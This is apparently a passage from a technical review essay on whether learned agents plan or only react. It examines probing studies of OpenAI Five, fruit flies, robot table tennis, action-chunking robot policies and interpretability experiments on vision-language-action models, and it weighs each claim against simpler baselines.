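ForageWorld advances only when the agent acts, but *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, runs continuously. OpenAI Five, which played the reigning world champions in April 2019, used five recurrent networks, one per character. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) reports that training passed error signals back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, at a time. Each network therefore chose an action about every 0.13 seconds,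 which limited how quickly it could respond to a surprise. An attack 30 to 90 seconds in the future was roughly 230 to 680 decisions away.

Raiman and colleagues wanted to know whether the hidden states contained information about such distant events. They trained decoders, small multi-layer networks, to output a number that rises as an event approaches. For a milestone such as the destruction of a tower, the correct answer at step t was:

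yₜ = max(γ × yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the milestone occurs on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before a tower falls, about 0.78 thirty seconds earlier, 0.6 a minute earlier and 0.47 a minute and a half earlier. It is close to 0 if no tower will fall for a long time.

OpenAI trained the system on 34-second slices of play without waiting for games to finish, so what happened after a slice ended was unknown. Raiman and colleagues used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice instead. If that prediction was 0.8, they labeled a moment 20 seconds earlier about 0.68. Value functions in reinforcement learning learn about distant rewards in the same way, using a later estimate in place of the outcome.

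The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the system played against itself and reported evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against the champions, the decoders predicted that the team would attack the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to attack them, and the decoders also predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base. The team attacked those towers after another 29 seconds. In the second game, the decoders stopped predicting an attack on one tower when an enemy character arrived to defend it.

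These predictions may not come from the agents' intentions. The same method predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and those predictions kept improving until the end of training, long after predictions about the agents' own team had levelled off. OpenAI Five did not choose the enemy's targets, so its hidden states must have contained information about likely events as well as any plans. A decoder that predicts an attack by the agents' own team may be using the same kind of information. The withdrawn prediction is equally ambiguous, because a planner would reconsider when a defender arrived, but any forecast would also rate an attack as less likely.

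The layout of the game makes some of these events easy to guess. Towers stand along three lanes, and a team has to destroy the outer tower in a lane before it can damage the next one. A rule that picks the nearest tower open to attack would often be right. Raiman and colleagues don't compare their decoders with such a rule, or with decoders that read the game state directly. Since the decoders have several layers, they could also infer the likely target from information about the current game state.

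Raiman and colleagues did not edit the hidden states, so the decoded targets may have influenced the characters' decisions or only been correlated with them. An intervention would be harder to interpret here than in Sokoban, because each of the five characters had its own hidden state. Editing one character's state might send that character off alone, or it might have no effect because the other four were already heading for the original target.

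### What a fly will do next

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that the ForageWorld and *Dota 2* studies lack. The researchers reanalysed recordings from nine fruit flies walking on a small floating ball in the dark, with their heads held still. The flies made 3,786 sharp turns. The researchers tried to predict whether each turn would be left or right from activity 15 to 8 seconds earlier in a brain region called the inferior posterior slope.

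Kutscher and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier on how fast the fly had been walking and turning during the same seven seconds. This is an extrapolation baseline, because a fly that has been veering left may keep going left. They scored left and right turns separately and averaged the two scores, so guessing scores 50% even though the flies turned right more often.

The researchers ran the same test on simulated flies whose networks had learned without external reward. Ten times a second, each network chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. They compared 20 training objectives, and DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need") best matched the real flies. DIAYN gives the network one of 50 arbitrary labels at the start of each episode and rewards behaviour that makes the label easy to identify from the network's sensory states.

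| Subject | Internal activity | Past movement | Raw body senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | not tested |
| Simulated fly, DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| Simulated fly, NGU (a curiosity objective) | 65.4% | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Simulated fly, DIAYN network before training | 53.9% | 52.3% | 54.5% |

For the real flies, brain activity predicted turns 6 percentage points more accurately than past movement did. For the DIAYN network, the gap was 7.4 points. The network's input from its body, including joint angles and speeds, is a stricter baseline (last column). That input predicted turns with 79.1% accuracy, and the network's internal activity added only 3 points. The NGU network's activity predicted turns nearly as accurately as the flies' brain activity, which would have looked like evidence of foresight without the baselines. However, it was less accurate than both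 baselines.

The results from real flies should also be compared with a baseline that uses only each fly's turning preference. Kutscher and colleagues pooled the turns of all nine flies, some of which had extreme preferences. One turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. The published counts imply that always guessing a fly's more common direction would score 61.4%, or 63.2% after allowing for the overall excess of right turns. Both figures are higher than the past-movement baseline. If brain activity reveals which fly it came from, that may explain part of its advantage over past movement. Testing the classifier on flies it had not seen, or scoring each fly separately, would show whether it does.

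The same problem is worse with the simulated flies. Each fly kept a single label for its whole 30-minute test, the label was an input to the network, and some labels led to strong turning preferences. A classifier could therefore do well just by detecting the label. Training episodes also lasted only five seconds, so reward never directly favoured preparing a turn eight or more seconds ahead. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects a persistent strategy for exploring, which is more like a general tendency than a plan for a particular turn.

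### A gate trained to prefer prediction

*Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* (Lago, 2026) models how infants might progress from reacting to predicting. The experiments involved no infants, only a simulated cursor that had to reach a goal on a horizontal line. A small network, the "gate", produced a number between 0 and 1 that indicated how strongly to favour predictive over reactive control.

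Lago measured how much this number differed between long, easy reaches and short ones that demanded precision. The difference grew with the number of recent steps the gate could use, from 0.01 with four steps to 0.045 with eight and 0.192 with 32, and levelled off at about 0.198 with 64 or more. So the gate needed a memory of at least eight steps to treat easy and difficult reaches differently, and a longer one to do so clearly.

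In the experiment, Lago trained the gate towards a preset target for each level of difficulty and gave it the difficulty as an input. An oracle supplied the cursor's actions. The results therefore show how much memory this gate needs to reproduce a preference its designer had already chosen. The experiment did not test whether a learner discovers for itself when prediction is worthwhile.

### Football and table tennis

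In fast sports, a player has to start moving before the ball arrives, so almost any competent play looks anticipatory. Haarnoja and colleagues trained small humanoid robots to play one-against-one football and reported that the robots learned to anticipate the ball's movements and block shots (*Learning agile soccer skills for a bipedal robot with deep reinforcement learning*, 2024). Reactive rules that use only current positions and speeds could explain both behaviours. A defender that keeps moving onto the line between the ball and its own goal will block many shots. If it aims for a point ahead of the ball, further ahead when the ball is rolling faster, it will intercept passes too.

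*Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (2026) describes Ace, a table tennis robot developed by Sony AI. Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs, but AESOP Academy (2026) reports that it won only one of seven games against two professionals. AESOP Academy puts Ace's delay from sensing to movement at 20.2 milliseconds, about a tenth of a human player's. A ball that crosses the 2.74-metre table in half a second travels about 11 centimetres during Ace's delay and more than a metre during a human's. Ace can therefore react to events that a human player would have to predict.

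AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) includes film of the robot, Ace, changing its swing in a split second when the ball clips the net. No player could have planned for that bounce, so the correction is evidence of fast feedback. Ace's controller learned by model-free reinforcement learning, and the system measures the ball's spin as well as its movement. Position, speed and spin largely determine where a ball in flight will go, so a network can map each combination to a good swing without representing the ball's path. A planner that replans quickly enough could also make this correction.

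A humanoid playing table tennis has to move its whole body into position, which takes longer than swinging an arm. *PACE* (2025), a training method for this task, reports that it was hard to get a single policy to anticipate the ball and coordinate the body at the same time. It therefore trains a separate network to predict the ball's path and gives the policy an estimate of how far the robot should shift. With that estimate, even a reactive policy can start early, because it only has to move to the indicated place. Freeman and colleagues found that predictors could emerge from reward alone in a simple pole-balancing task. The difficulty reported in *PACE* suggests that this may not carry over easily to a complex body, although a larger network or longer training might have succeeded.

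In table tennis, predicting where an opponent will hit the ball is harder than predicting its flight, which is mostly physics. In *LATTE-MV*, Etaat, Kalaria and colleagues (2025) reconstructed matches in three dimensions from ordinary video and built a controller that forecasts the opponent's next action and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. In simulation, the controller returned 59.0% of high-speed hits, compared with 49.9% for a version that did not anticipate. The developers built this ability in, so it didn't emerge, but the improvement gives some idea of how much a learned policy could benefit from developing it.

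One could test whether a learned policy uses such cues by hiding the opponent until the racket meets the ball and comparing the robot's returns with those from normal play. A robot that reacts only to the ball would do equally well in both conditions. If its returns got worse, it must have been using the opponent's movements, but it might still have learned only to step left when the racket turns a certain way.

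Planning would be easier to recognise in the robot's choice of shots. A human player may hit the ball wide to one side to leave the other side open for the next stroke. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) separates this kind of strategy from motor execution in humanoid table tennis, so researchers have a specific part of the system to examine. They would still have to find out whether that part compares the rallies that different shots might lead to or has only learned that wide shots tend to win points.

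## Robot policies that commit to short sequences of actions

Large vision-language-action models (VLAs) react far more slowly than Ace, the table tennis robot. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, took at least 321 milliseconds per computation even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. A robot running at 50 Hz needs 16 commands in that time. Large policies therefore usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from a single computation. Researchers can read what the robot will do next directly from the chunk, without decoding a hidden state, but a list of future actions isn't necessarily the result of planning.

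### Why large policies output chunks

A chunk of actions gives the robot commands to execute while the network computes. π0.5, the VLA that Black and colleagues used on real robots, outputs 50 actions at a time, which last one second at 50 Hz.

Chunks also keep behaviour consistent. Suppose a box stands in the middle of the corridor, and half of the human demonstrators steered left of it and half right. A policy that picks one action at a time might choose left at one step and right at the next, while a policy that commits to a chunk keeps to one side until the chunk ends.

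Three quantities describe how a robot uses chunks:

- The prediction horizon, H, is the number of actions in a chunk.
- The execution horizon, s, is the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk before it switches to a new one.
- The inference delay, d, is the number of whole control steps between taking an observation and having the chunk based on it.

At 50 Hz, 100 milliseconds of inference gives d = 5, so the robot carries out five more actions from its old chunk while it waits. The new chunk begins at the moment of the observation, so its first five actions are out of date when it arrives, and the robot starts with the sixth. If it then carries out 25 actions, the last one is based on an image that is 580 milliseconds old.

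Many robots avoid the overlap by stopping at the end of each chunk until the next one is ready, which is called synchronous inference. A robot arm above a table can usually hold its position while it waits, but a robot balancing something can't. According to Black and colleagues, the pauses also change how the robot moves, so the policy faces conditions absent from its training data. Asynchronous inference removes the pauses by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

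The execution horizon determines how long the robot stays committed to a chunk. Suppose a box falls into the doorway robot's path just after the camera has taken a picture. With s = 25 and d = 5, the camera takes the next picture 25 steps later, and the chunk based on that picture is ready 5 steps after that. The robot drives 60 centimetres before it can respond to the box. With s = 5, it drives only 20 centimetres, but it switches chunks ten times a second instead of twice, and each switch can change the robot's plan.

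### Left, right or into the box

Suppose the robot's current chunk steers left of the box, and then the policy takes a new image and generates a chunk that steers right. Either route would work, but by the time the new chunk arrives, the robot has been turning left for 100 milliseconds, and the sixth action of that chunk suits a robot that has been turning right. If the robot switches to the new chunk, it swerves and may clip the box. If it averages the two chunks, the turns cancel out and it drives straight into the box.

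Black and colleagues illustrate the same failure with two paths, one above an obstacle and one below it. Switching between them would require an acceleration far outside the training data. Averaging the two paths, known as temporal ensembling, reduces the acceleration but produces poor actions.

The new chunk can differ from the old one even if the box hasn't moved. Many VLAs generate chunks by flow matching, a method related to the diffusion used in image generators. The network starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a plausible chunk for the current image. When the demonstrations contain two ways past the box, different random numbers can produce chunks that take the robot past it on different sides.

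### Freezing the actions that are certain to happen

Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, borrows a technique for filling in missing parts of images. It treats the actions the robot is certain to carry out as the known part of the picture and generates the rest to match. With 50-action chunks, an execution horizon of 25 and a delay of 5, it works as follows:

1. After 25 actions of the old chunk, the policy starts generating a new one from the latest observation. The robot will carry out the next 5 old actions whatever happens, because nothing can replace them in time.
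2. The algorithm sets those 5 actions as the target for the start of the new chunk. Black and colleagues call this freezing them.
3. At each refinement step, the algorithm estimates what the finished chunk will look like and compares it with the old one. It then adjusts the whole chunk to reduce the difference.
4. The next 20 actions also overlap with the old chunk, but the robot doesn't have to carry out the old versions. The algorithm pulls the new actions towards them with a weight that falls over time. The last 25 actions have no old counterpart, so their weight is zero.
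5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot continues from its sixth action.

If i is an action's position in the new chunk, counting from 0, its weight in the partly free region is

W = c × (eᶜ − 1) / (e − 1), where c = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1).

In this example, the sixth action has a weight of 0.88, the sixteenth 0.17 and the twenty-fifth 0.001. If the old chunk steers left of the box, the new one probably will too, but a new image can still change the later part of the route. Black and colleagues found that freezing alone often failed to prevent a change of strategy, especially when the delay was short and few actions were frozen.

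The frozen actions are the recent commands that the delayed decision process adds to the state. Real-time chunking supplies them to the policy while the robot is acting, without retraining it.

The method works only if d ≤ s ≤ H − d, where s is the execution horizon, d is the delay in steps, and H is the number of actions in a chunk. The execution horizon has to be at least d because the computer must finish computing one chunk before it starts the next. It can be at most H − d because the old chunk must still have d actions left for the robot to carry out while the new one is computed. With 50 actions per chunk and a delay of 5 steps, s can be anything from 5 to 45. If the delay exceeds 25 steps, or half a second at 50 Hz, no value of s works.

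Black and colleagues first tested the method on 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. They used Kinetix, a physics simulator in which the agent applies forces and can't simply hold its position. The chunks had 8 actions, and the delay ranged from 0 to 4 steps. Real-time chunking handled delay best, and its lead over the other methods grew as the delay increased. It also did better the more often it switched chunks, so smoother joins let the policy benefit from fresh observations. Temporal ensembling did poorly even without delay.

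The researchers tested six tasks on a real two-armed robot: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding assorted laundry and putting dishes in a sink. The robot normally had a delay of about 6 steps. They also tested it with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, which raised the total to about 11 or 16 steps. They ran 480 episodes in total and measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

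Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, although its lead was statistically significant only with injected delay. The injected delay did not reduce its throughput, but steadily reduced that of synchronous inference. At the longer delays, two versions of temporal ensembling made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

Real-time chunking finished tasks sooner even when the researchers excluded the synchronous robot's pauses, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. In five of the tasks, the robot could keep trying until time ran out, which can hide individual errors. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in lighting the candle, where the robot had only one attempt. However, each method had only ten trials per task at each delay.

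The corrections take time to compute. They raised the model's latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds, about one extra control step.

### Training for the delay

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, argue that a problem remains even when chunks join smoothly. Training pairs every action in a chunk with the image from the chunk's start. With a delay, the robot first carries out d actions the policy chose from an older image, then continues with the new chunk.

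The method, REMAC, exposes the policy to this mismatch during training. It picks a random delay, ignores the policy's errors on that many actions at the start of the chunk, and trains the policy on the rest. It also gradually replaces the recorded actions in the training input with the policy's own predictions, which are closer to what the policy will encounter on the robot. REMAC adds at most 1.5% more parameters and no computing time when the robot acts.

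On the Kinetix tasks with a delay of 4 steps, simple switching succeeded 45.1% of the time and REMAC 77.9%. Adding the same parameters without the new training method gave 42.8%, so the extra capacity didn't explain the gain. Running real-time chunking on top of a REMAC policy raised success slightly, to 79.1%. REMAC also improved results without any delay, from 82.8% to 88.8%, so part of the benefit is unrelated to latency.

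Wang and colleagues also tested a real arm at 15 Hz on tasks such as grasping a Rubik's cube a centimetre narrower than the gripper's opening. Real-time chunking added 55 to 64 milliseconds of latency in their system, nearly a whole control step. It performed worse than REMAC, and its performance fell considerably when they injected up to 150 milliseconds of further delay. Black and colleagues had found no such loss with 200 milliseconds of injected delay. Surprisingly, simple switching held up comparatively well at the longer delays. Wang and colleagues suggest that the robot switched chunks less often at those delays, so there were fewer bad joins.

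### Predicting what the camera will show

A policy could instead predict what the scene will be when its next actions begin, and choose those actions based on the prediction. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou et al., 2026) adds a small network to an existing VLA to make this prediction. It first estimates the robot's future position by adding the committed movements to the last measured position, then applies a learned correction because motors don't follow commands exactly.

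It then predicts the camera's view by modifying the features that the VLA's vision encoder extracts from the image, rather than by generating a picture. It shifts the features of the arm and gripper to where the committed movements should take them, and fills in parts of the scene that the arm will uncover. The VLA receives the result in place of a current observation, so its new chunk begins when the robot is ready for it, and no actions are out of date. The extra network has about 5 million parameters and takes 3 milliseconds.

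Jiang and colleagues tested each part on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, using SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters. With a delay of 20 steps, the robot succeeded 0.7% of the time without predictions, 5.8% with a predicted position and 67.5% with both a predicted position and a predicted view. Training the predictor further to produce inputs that led SmolVLA to the right actions raised this to 69.4%.

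These figures overstate the value of prediction, because in the version without it the robot carried out each late chunk from the beginning, even though the first 20 actions were out of date. Simply skipping those actions gave 56.2%. FutureRTC improves on that fairer baseline by about 13 percentage points.

The forecast covers changes that the robot itself causes. In the corridor, it could include how the box will look when the robot is 10 centimetres closer. It could hardly include someone pulling the box away, because the network receives only the latest image and the first image of the episode, which are a poor guide to how fast anything else is moving.

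### Does commitment hold a robot to the wrong course?

*JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the VLA's input at the moment of the switch, but trains the predictor together with the part of the VLA that generates actions. Qu and colleagues criticise methods that make each chunk continue the committed actions. At high latency, the committed actions take up more of the chunk, and Qu and colleagues argue that these actions can keep the robot on its earlier course when the scene requires a different one.

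Their main example is training-time real-time chunking, a later version of the method. It trains the policy to continue from committed actions instead of correcting each chunk as the robot moves. The table compares it with other methods using π0.5 on LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues ran the tests in the first three columns of results, and Qu and colleagues ran the others. VLASH, another method in both sets of tests, predicts the robot's position but still uses the old image.

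| Success rate (%) | s = 25, d = 5 | s = 25, d = 10 | s = 25, d = 15 | s = 10, d = 5 | s = 10, d = 10 | s = 15, d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple switching | 89.5 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 94.5 | 73.5 | 32.4 |
| Temporal ensembling | 87.8 | 84.3 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 53.5 | 33.0 |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 89.2 | 72.5 | 31.1 |
| Training-time real-time chunking | 89.4 | 84.0 | 77.9 | 94.5 | 74.4 | 34.6 |
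| REMAC | 90.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 | 94.7 | 80.1 | 46.5 |
| VLASH | 88.0 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 52.5 | 45.7 | 22.2 |
| FutureRTC | 94.2 | 92.4 | 91.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| JEPA-Tuner | not tested | not tested | not tested | 95.8 | 85.4 | 58.2 |

At the longest delay in Qu and colleagues' test, training-time real-time chunking falls to 34.6%, but simple switching, which doesn't tie the new chunk to the old one, falls to 32.4%. Commitment therefore can't be the main cause of the drop. Old observations, which affect both methods, are a more likely cause and would also explain JEPA-Tuner's lead.

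Their results with SmolVLA fit the criticism even less well. Training-time real-time chunking was 13 percentage points behind simple switching at a delay of 5 steps, but 4.5 points ahead at 15. If committed actions did more harm as they filled more of the chunk, training-time real-time chunking should have fallen further behind at the longer delay.

Experiments on two kinds of real robot arm further support the criticism. Training-time real-time chunking made the smoothest switches in all eight combinations of task and delay, but JEPA-Tuner succeeded more often in six. In one task, the robot had to put a toy-sized banana into a box, with a delay of two-thirds of a second between requesting a chunk and using it. JEPA-Tuner and simple switching both succeeded in all 20 trials, although simple switching made the largest jumps. Training-time real-time chunking succeeded in 16. Smooth movement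 is evidently not enough for success, but with 20 trials per condition, many of the differences amount to only a few trials.

The two LIBERO tests also gave different results. At a delay of 15 steps, simple switching scored 76.3% in one and 32.4% in the other. Jiang and colleagues had the robot carry out 25 actions from each chunk, and Qu and colleagues 15, so the robot in the second test switched chunks more often. A longer commitment does little harm in a scene where little moves unless the robot moves it, and Wang and colleagues' explanation for the resilience of simple switching is consistent with this. But the teams also used different trained versions of the policies, and VLASH's scores differ by 35 points even at the shortest delay. Neither team tested the other's method, so the table can't show whether FutureRTC or JEPA-Tuner is better.

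### Whether a chunk is a plan

Like a plan, a chunk represents future actions and determines what the robot does now. Planning also requires evaluating those actions against a goal, but outputting a chunk doesn't guarantee that the policy has done this. A flow-matching policy, for example, turns one set of random numbers into one chunk. If the chunk takes the robot left around a box, the random numbers may have determined the direction, and the network may never have represented the route on the right. The network could still compare routes internally, but finding out would require studying its internal activity.

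Bidirectional decoding, one of the methods that Black and colleagues tested, generates many candidate chunks and selects one to keep successive chunks consistent. It compares the actions in the chunks without simulating where each chunk would take the robot.

FutureRTC and JEPA-Tuner use a forward model to compensate for delay, and they predict only the outcomes of actions that the robot can no longer change. To plan with the same model, the robot would have to predict the results of several action chunks it had not yet committed to and choose among them.

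Real-time chunking makes a robot look more purposeful because once the robot has started moving left, for example, it keeps moving left. An algorithm outside the network produces this persistence, and it works the same way whether the original choice was good or bad.

A chunk may also reproduce the timing of the demonstrations. Suppose the human demonstrators usually held the gripper above a cup for half a second before closing it. At 50 Hz, a policy trained on their recordings may output 25 nearly motionless actions followed by a grasp. The network may have learned only that a grasp follows a pause of that length, though the sequence could look like a carefully timed plan.

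An experimenter could check this by placing the cup at a distance that the demonstrations did not cover and examining the chunk before the robot moves. If the gripper would close after the usual number of steps, even if it had not reached the cup, the policy has copied the timing of the demonstrations. If the timing fits the new distance, the policy has learned something more general, but that could still be a stored response rather than a plan.

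### Learning to prepare for the next chunk

Ordinary training gives a policy little reason to prepare for anything beyond the end of its chunk. *AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds such a reason without training the network to predict images. Its policy outputs an internal summary with each chunk. During training, a second copy of the part that generates actions produces the following chunk from that summary alone. The copy's weights slowly track the original's, and its errors can't change them directly, so training can reduce those errors only by making the summary more useful. The copy is used only during training, so the robot needs no extra computing time.

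On MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, this raised average success from 67.8% to 81.2% with chunks of 8 actions. Some of the gain may come from training on a longer stretch of each demonstration. A policy trained to output 16 actions at once reached 74.3%, about half of the improvement, but one trained to output 24 fell to 60.4%. When Yang and colleagues prevented the errors on the next chunk from changing the summary, the benefit disappeared. The gain also depended on how quickly the copy tracked the original. When it tracked a little faster, success was 76.7%, only slightly above the 16-action policy.

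The benefit carried over to a real robot. Across six tasks with 50 trials each, the average success rate rose from 77.0% to 86.3%. The robot threaded a shoelace in 50% of trials, up from 36%, and fitted earphones into their case in 86%, up from 74%.

Yang and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the summary contained information about the future. In one simulated block-stacking task, a probe predicted the block's future position with an average error of 9.5 pixels, compared with 15.8 for a policy without the extra training. On ten MetaWorld tasks, the error fell only from 2.7 to 2.5 pixels. The comparison is useful because both policies see the same images, but a more accurate record of the block's current position would also help predict its future position. In the stacking task, probes of the network's description of the scene, before it generated any actions, showed almost as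 large a drop in error (from 16.4 to 10.2 pixels). Most of the improvement may therefore come from a better description of the scene rather than a forecast of what the chosen actions will do.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues planned with the network. They fed it candidate chunks and compared the summary it produced for each with the summary of an image showing the goal. A search program repeatedly improved the candidates, and the robot carried out the best chunk before searching again. It came within 5 centimetres of the target 29.5% of the time, compared with 17.8% when the same program used a network without next-chunk training. Training on actions alone had thus produced a network that could serve, imperfectly, as a forward model. However, the researchers had to add the comparison themselves, and in normal use AdaPolicy generates one chunk and carries it out without this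 search.

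## What drives actions inside vision-language-action models

Large VLAs have no built-in search program like AdaPolicy's, but something similar could form inside a network with billions of weights. Researchers have looked inside these networks for predictions of how the scene will change, stored movements, and the route from an instruction to the arm's movements. They have found much relevant information in the networks' activity, but showing that this information controls the arm is much harder.

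### Predicting how the scene will change

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for predictions in OpenVLA, which learned only to copy demonstrated actions. The vision part of the model turns each camera image into embeddings, lists of numbers that describe patches of the image. Molinari and colleagues averaged these into one list, eₜ, and trained probes to predict how it would change over the next K steps:

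Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

The probe predicts the change in the embedding because one step barely alters the picture, so a probe predicting the next embedding could score well by repeating the current one.

Each probe used the activity in one of four layers, and the researchers scored it by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average change. On held-out data from four LIBERO task suites, the best probes scored 0.09 to 0.18 for changes over a single step and 0.52 to 0.67 for changes over 30 steps. Single-step changes are harder to predict because they are mostly noise. Scores fell beyond about 100 steps.

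Probes trained on shuffled data predicted nothing, which rules out chance. A stricter baseline gave the same kinds of probe only the current embedding. Probes given the layers' activity did better than this baseline in every suite and at every interval, and Molinari and colleagues conclude that the model's own computation, rather than the probe's, produces the information about what comes next. But they never changed the activity to see whether the arm would move differently. The layers may also just encode the present scene in a form easier for a probe to use, as AdaPolicy's seemed to.

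The 30-step result has another weakness. Over 30 steps, OpenVLA processes 30 new images and selects 30 actions, so most of Δe comes from actions it hasn't yet selected. A probe can still predict much of Δe by identifying the stage of the task, because the gripper usually lifts a mug after closing on it.

The evidence was weak in an early version of OpenVLA, where the embeddings sometimes beat the layers' activity. It was clearest in the fully pretrained model, but further training on LIBERO narrowed the advantage over the baseline. Molinari and colleagues conclude that broad pretraining builds the world model. Yet fine-tuning makes such policies good at LIBERO tasks, so if the predictions help to drive the arm, it's odd that they became harder to find.

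### What a candidate movement would do

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, made the prediction depend on a particular sequence of actions. They asked whether someone could calculate a physical quantity ψ, such as a mug's height, as it would be after the robot carried out an action chunk u in state x:

ψ after u = λ(x) · γ(u)

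Here λ(x) is the network's activity and γ(u) is a list of numbers calculated from the chunk. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

The doorway robot shows how this can work. If it turns only slightly, its sideways position after a chunk is approximately

position now × 1 + heading now × distance driven + 1 × drift from turning.

The first factor in each product describes the present state and the second describes the chunk. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the corridor, pointing 0.1 radians to the left. It drives one metre in one second while turning left at 0.2 radians per second. Its initial heading takes it 10 centimetres to the left and the turn adds another 10, so it ends up 20 centimetres from the middle.

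Jeong and colleagues proved that for a broad class of dynamics, some representation λ makes such calculations arbitrarily accurate for several quantities at once. Their proof doesn't show that training a VLA produces such a representation. The expansion used in the proof also suits smooth motion better than the moment when a gripper touches a mug.

The evidence about a trained model comes from OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs actions in chunks of eight. The experiment used one LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates. In 404 states, the researchers simulated 32 different chunks and recorded where the mugs went. A probe that combined the model's last-layer activity with the chunk predicted the mugs' movements in new episodes with an R² of 0.90 to 0.98. A simpler probe, in which a chunk has the same effect in every state, scored 0.80 to 0.95.

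Jeong and colleagues conclude that the activity encodes what an action will do to the objects. But they supplied the candidate chunks themselves, and their probe learned to combine them with the activity. Suppose the activity records only whether the gripper is holding the white mug, as 1 or 0. The probe can multiply that number by the hand's upward movement to get the mug's upward movement, even if OpenVLA-OFT never does so. The result shows that the model represents the present in a form useful for forecasting, but it gives no evidence that the model itself considers any of the 32 chunks.

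Jeong and colleagues also tried to control the quantities by adding numbers to the last layer's activity. When they chose the numbers based on how the rest of the network turns this activity into actions, the chosen quantity rose steadily in 138 of 140 tests. Editing along the direction that best revealed a quantity's current value often moved that quantity the wrong way. The successful edit is close to changing the actions directly, since only the part of the network that produces actions comes after it.

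Repeating the edit for 2.4 seconds could either bring the hand to 9 centimetres from the white mug or keep it 20 centimetres away, compared with 11.8 centimetres without the edit. But when the researchers used the edit to push the hand towards the other mug, the path bent by only a few centimetres and the robot still headed for the white one.

### Transplanting a movement into another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a policy that puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on request. When they moved the basket 5 centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. A planner that used the camera image would compare where the soup would land with the basket's position and move the release point 5 centimetres to the left.

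Replaying a memorised movement doesn't fully explain this failure either. A replayed movement would have released the soup where the basket used to be, only 5 centimetres off target and presumably still above the table. The basket's new position seems to have changed the movement, though not usefully. Grant and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Their main experiment transplanted internal activity from one task to another. In π0.5, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a separate 18-layer network, the "action expert", generates the actions. The researchers recorded the expert's activity while the robot did task A. They then gave the robot scene B and the instruction for task B, and at every step overwrote the activity in two of the expert's layers with the recording. If the recording represented a goal, such as putting the soup in the basket,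 the robot should have combined it with the new scene and looked for the objects there. If it represented a movement to fixed positions, the robot should have repeated task A's path.

The robot's actions were closer to those of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, and the robot completed task B in only 2.6%. Random activity of the same strength did not have this effect. Grant and colleagues conclude that the expert contains a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to places in the workspace.

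This conclusion depends on which layers they overwrote, and they chose the last two of the 18. Almost nothing remained after them that could have adjusted the movement to the new scene. The researchers' own formula for the resulting actions makes this clear:

final action = task A's action + (new starting noise − old starting noise)

The noise is the random input to flow matching, and the formula doesn't depend on scene B. Even the explicit planner in the doorway example would fail this test, because if someone replaced its motor commands with recorded ones, it would drive the recorded route whatever it had just planned.

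The 99.6% figure measures how often the directions of the robot's actions were more similar to task A's than to task B's, not how often the arm retraced task A's path. In one test, activity from task A injected in shuffled order still counted as an override in 87% of episodes. When the researchers compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 episodes, 87% were closer to task A's.

The results from other models were mixed. The rate was 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and 99.8% for X-VLA, but including near-ties lowered it to 77.9% and 39.5%, respectively. It was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, a VLA for humanoid robots, both close to the 50% expected from movements unrelated to either task. None of the five models often completed task B, so an injection can evidently ruin one task without reproducing the other.

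### The same test on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the transplant on a physical arm, using π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When they told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected the activity for stacking blocks, it stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they told it to stack the blocks but injected the activity for the toy task, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

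They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres away from where the injected movement required it to be. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper there, often on nothing. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order. This is weaker evidence against planning than it looks, because the injection again covered the last two layers, so the arm could not respond to what the cameras showed.

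Without injection, and given the ordinary instruction for the task, the arm reached for the displaced object in its new position. This policy therefore uses the scene to decide where to move, and the injection caused the failure to adjust.

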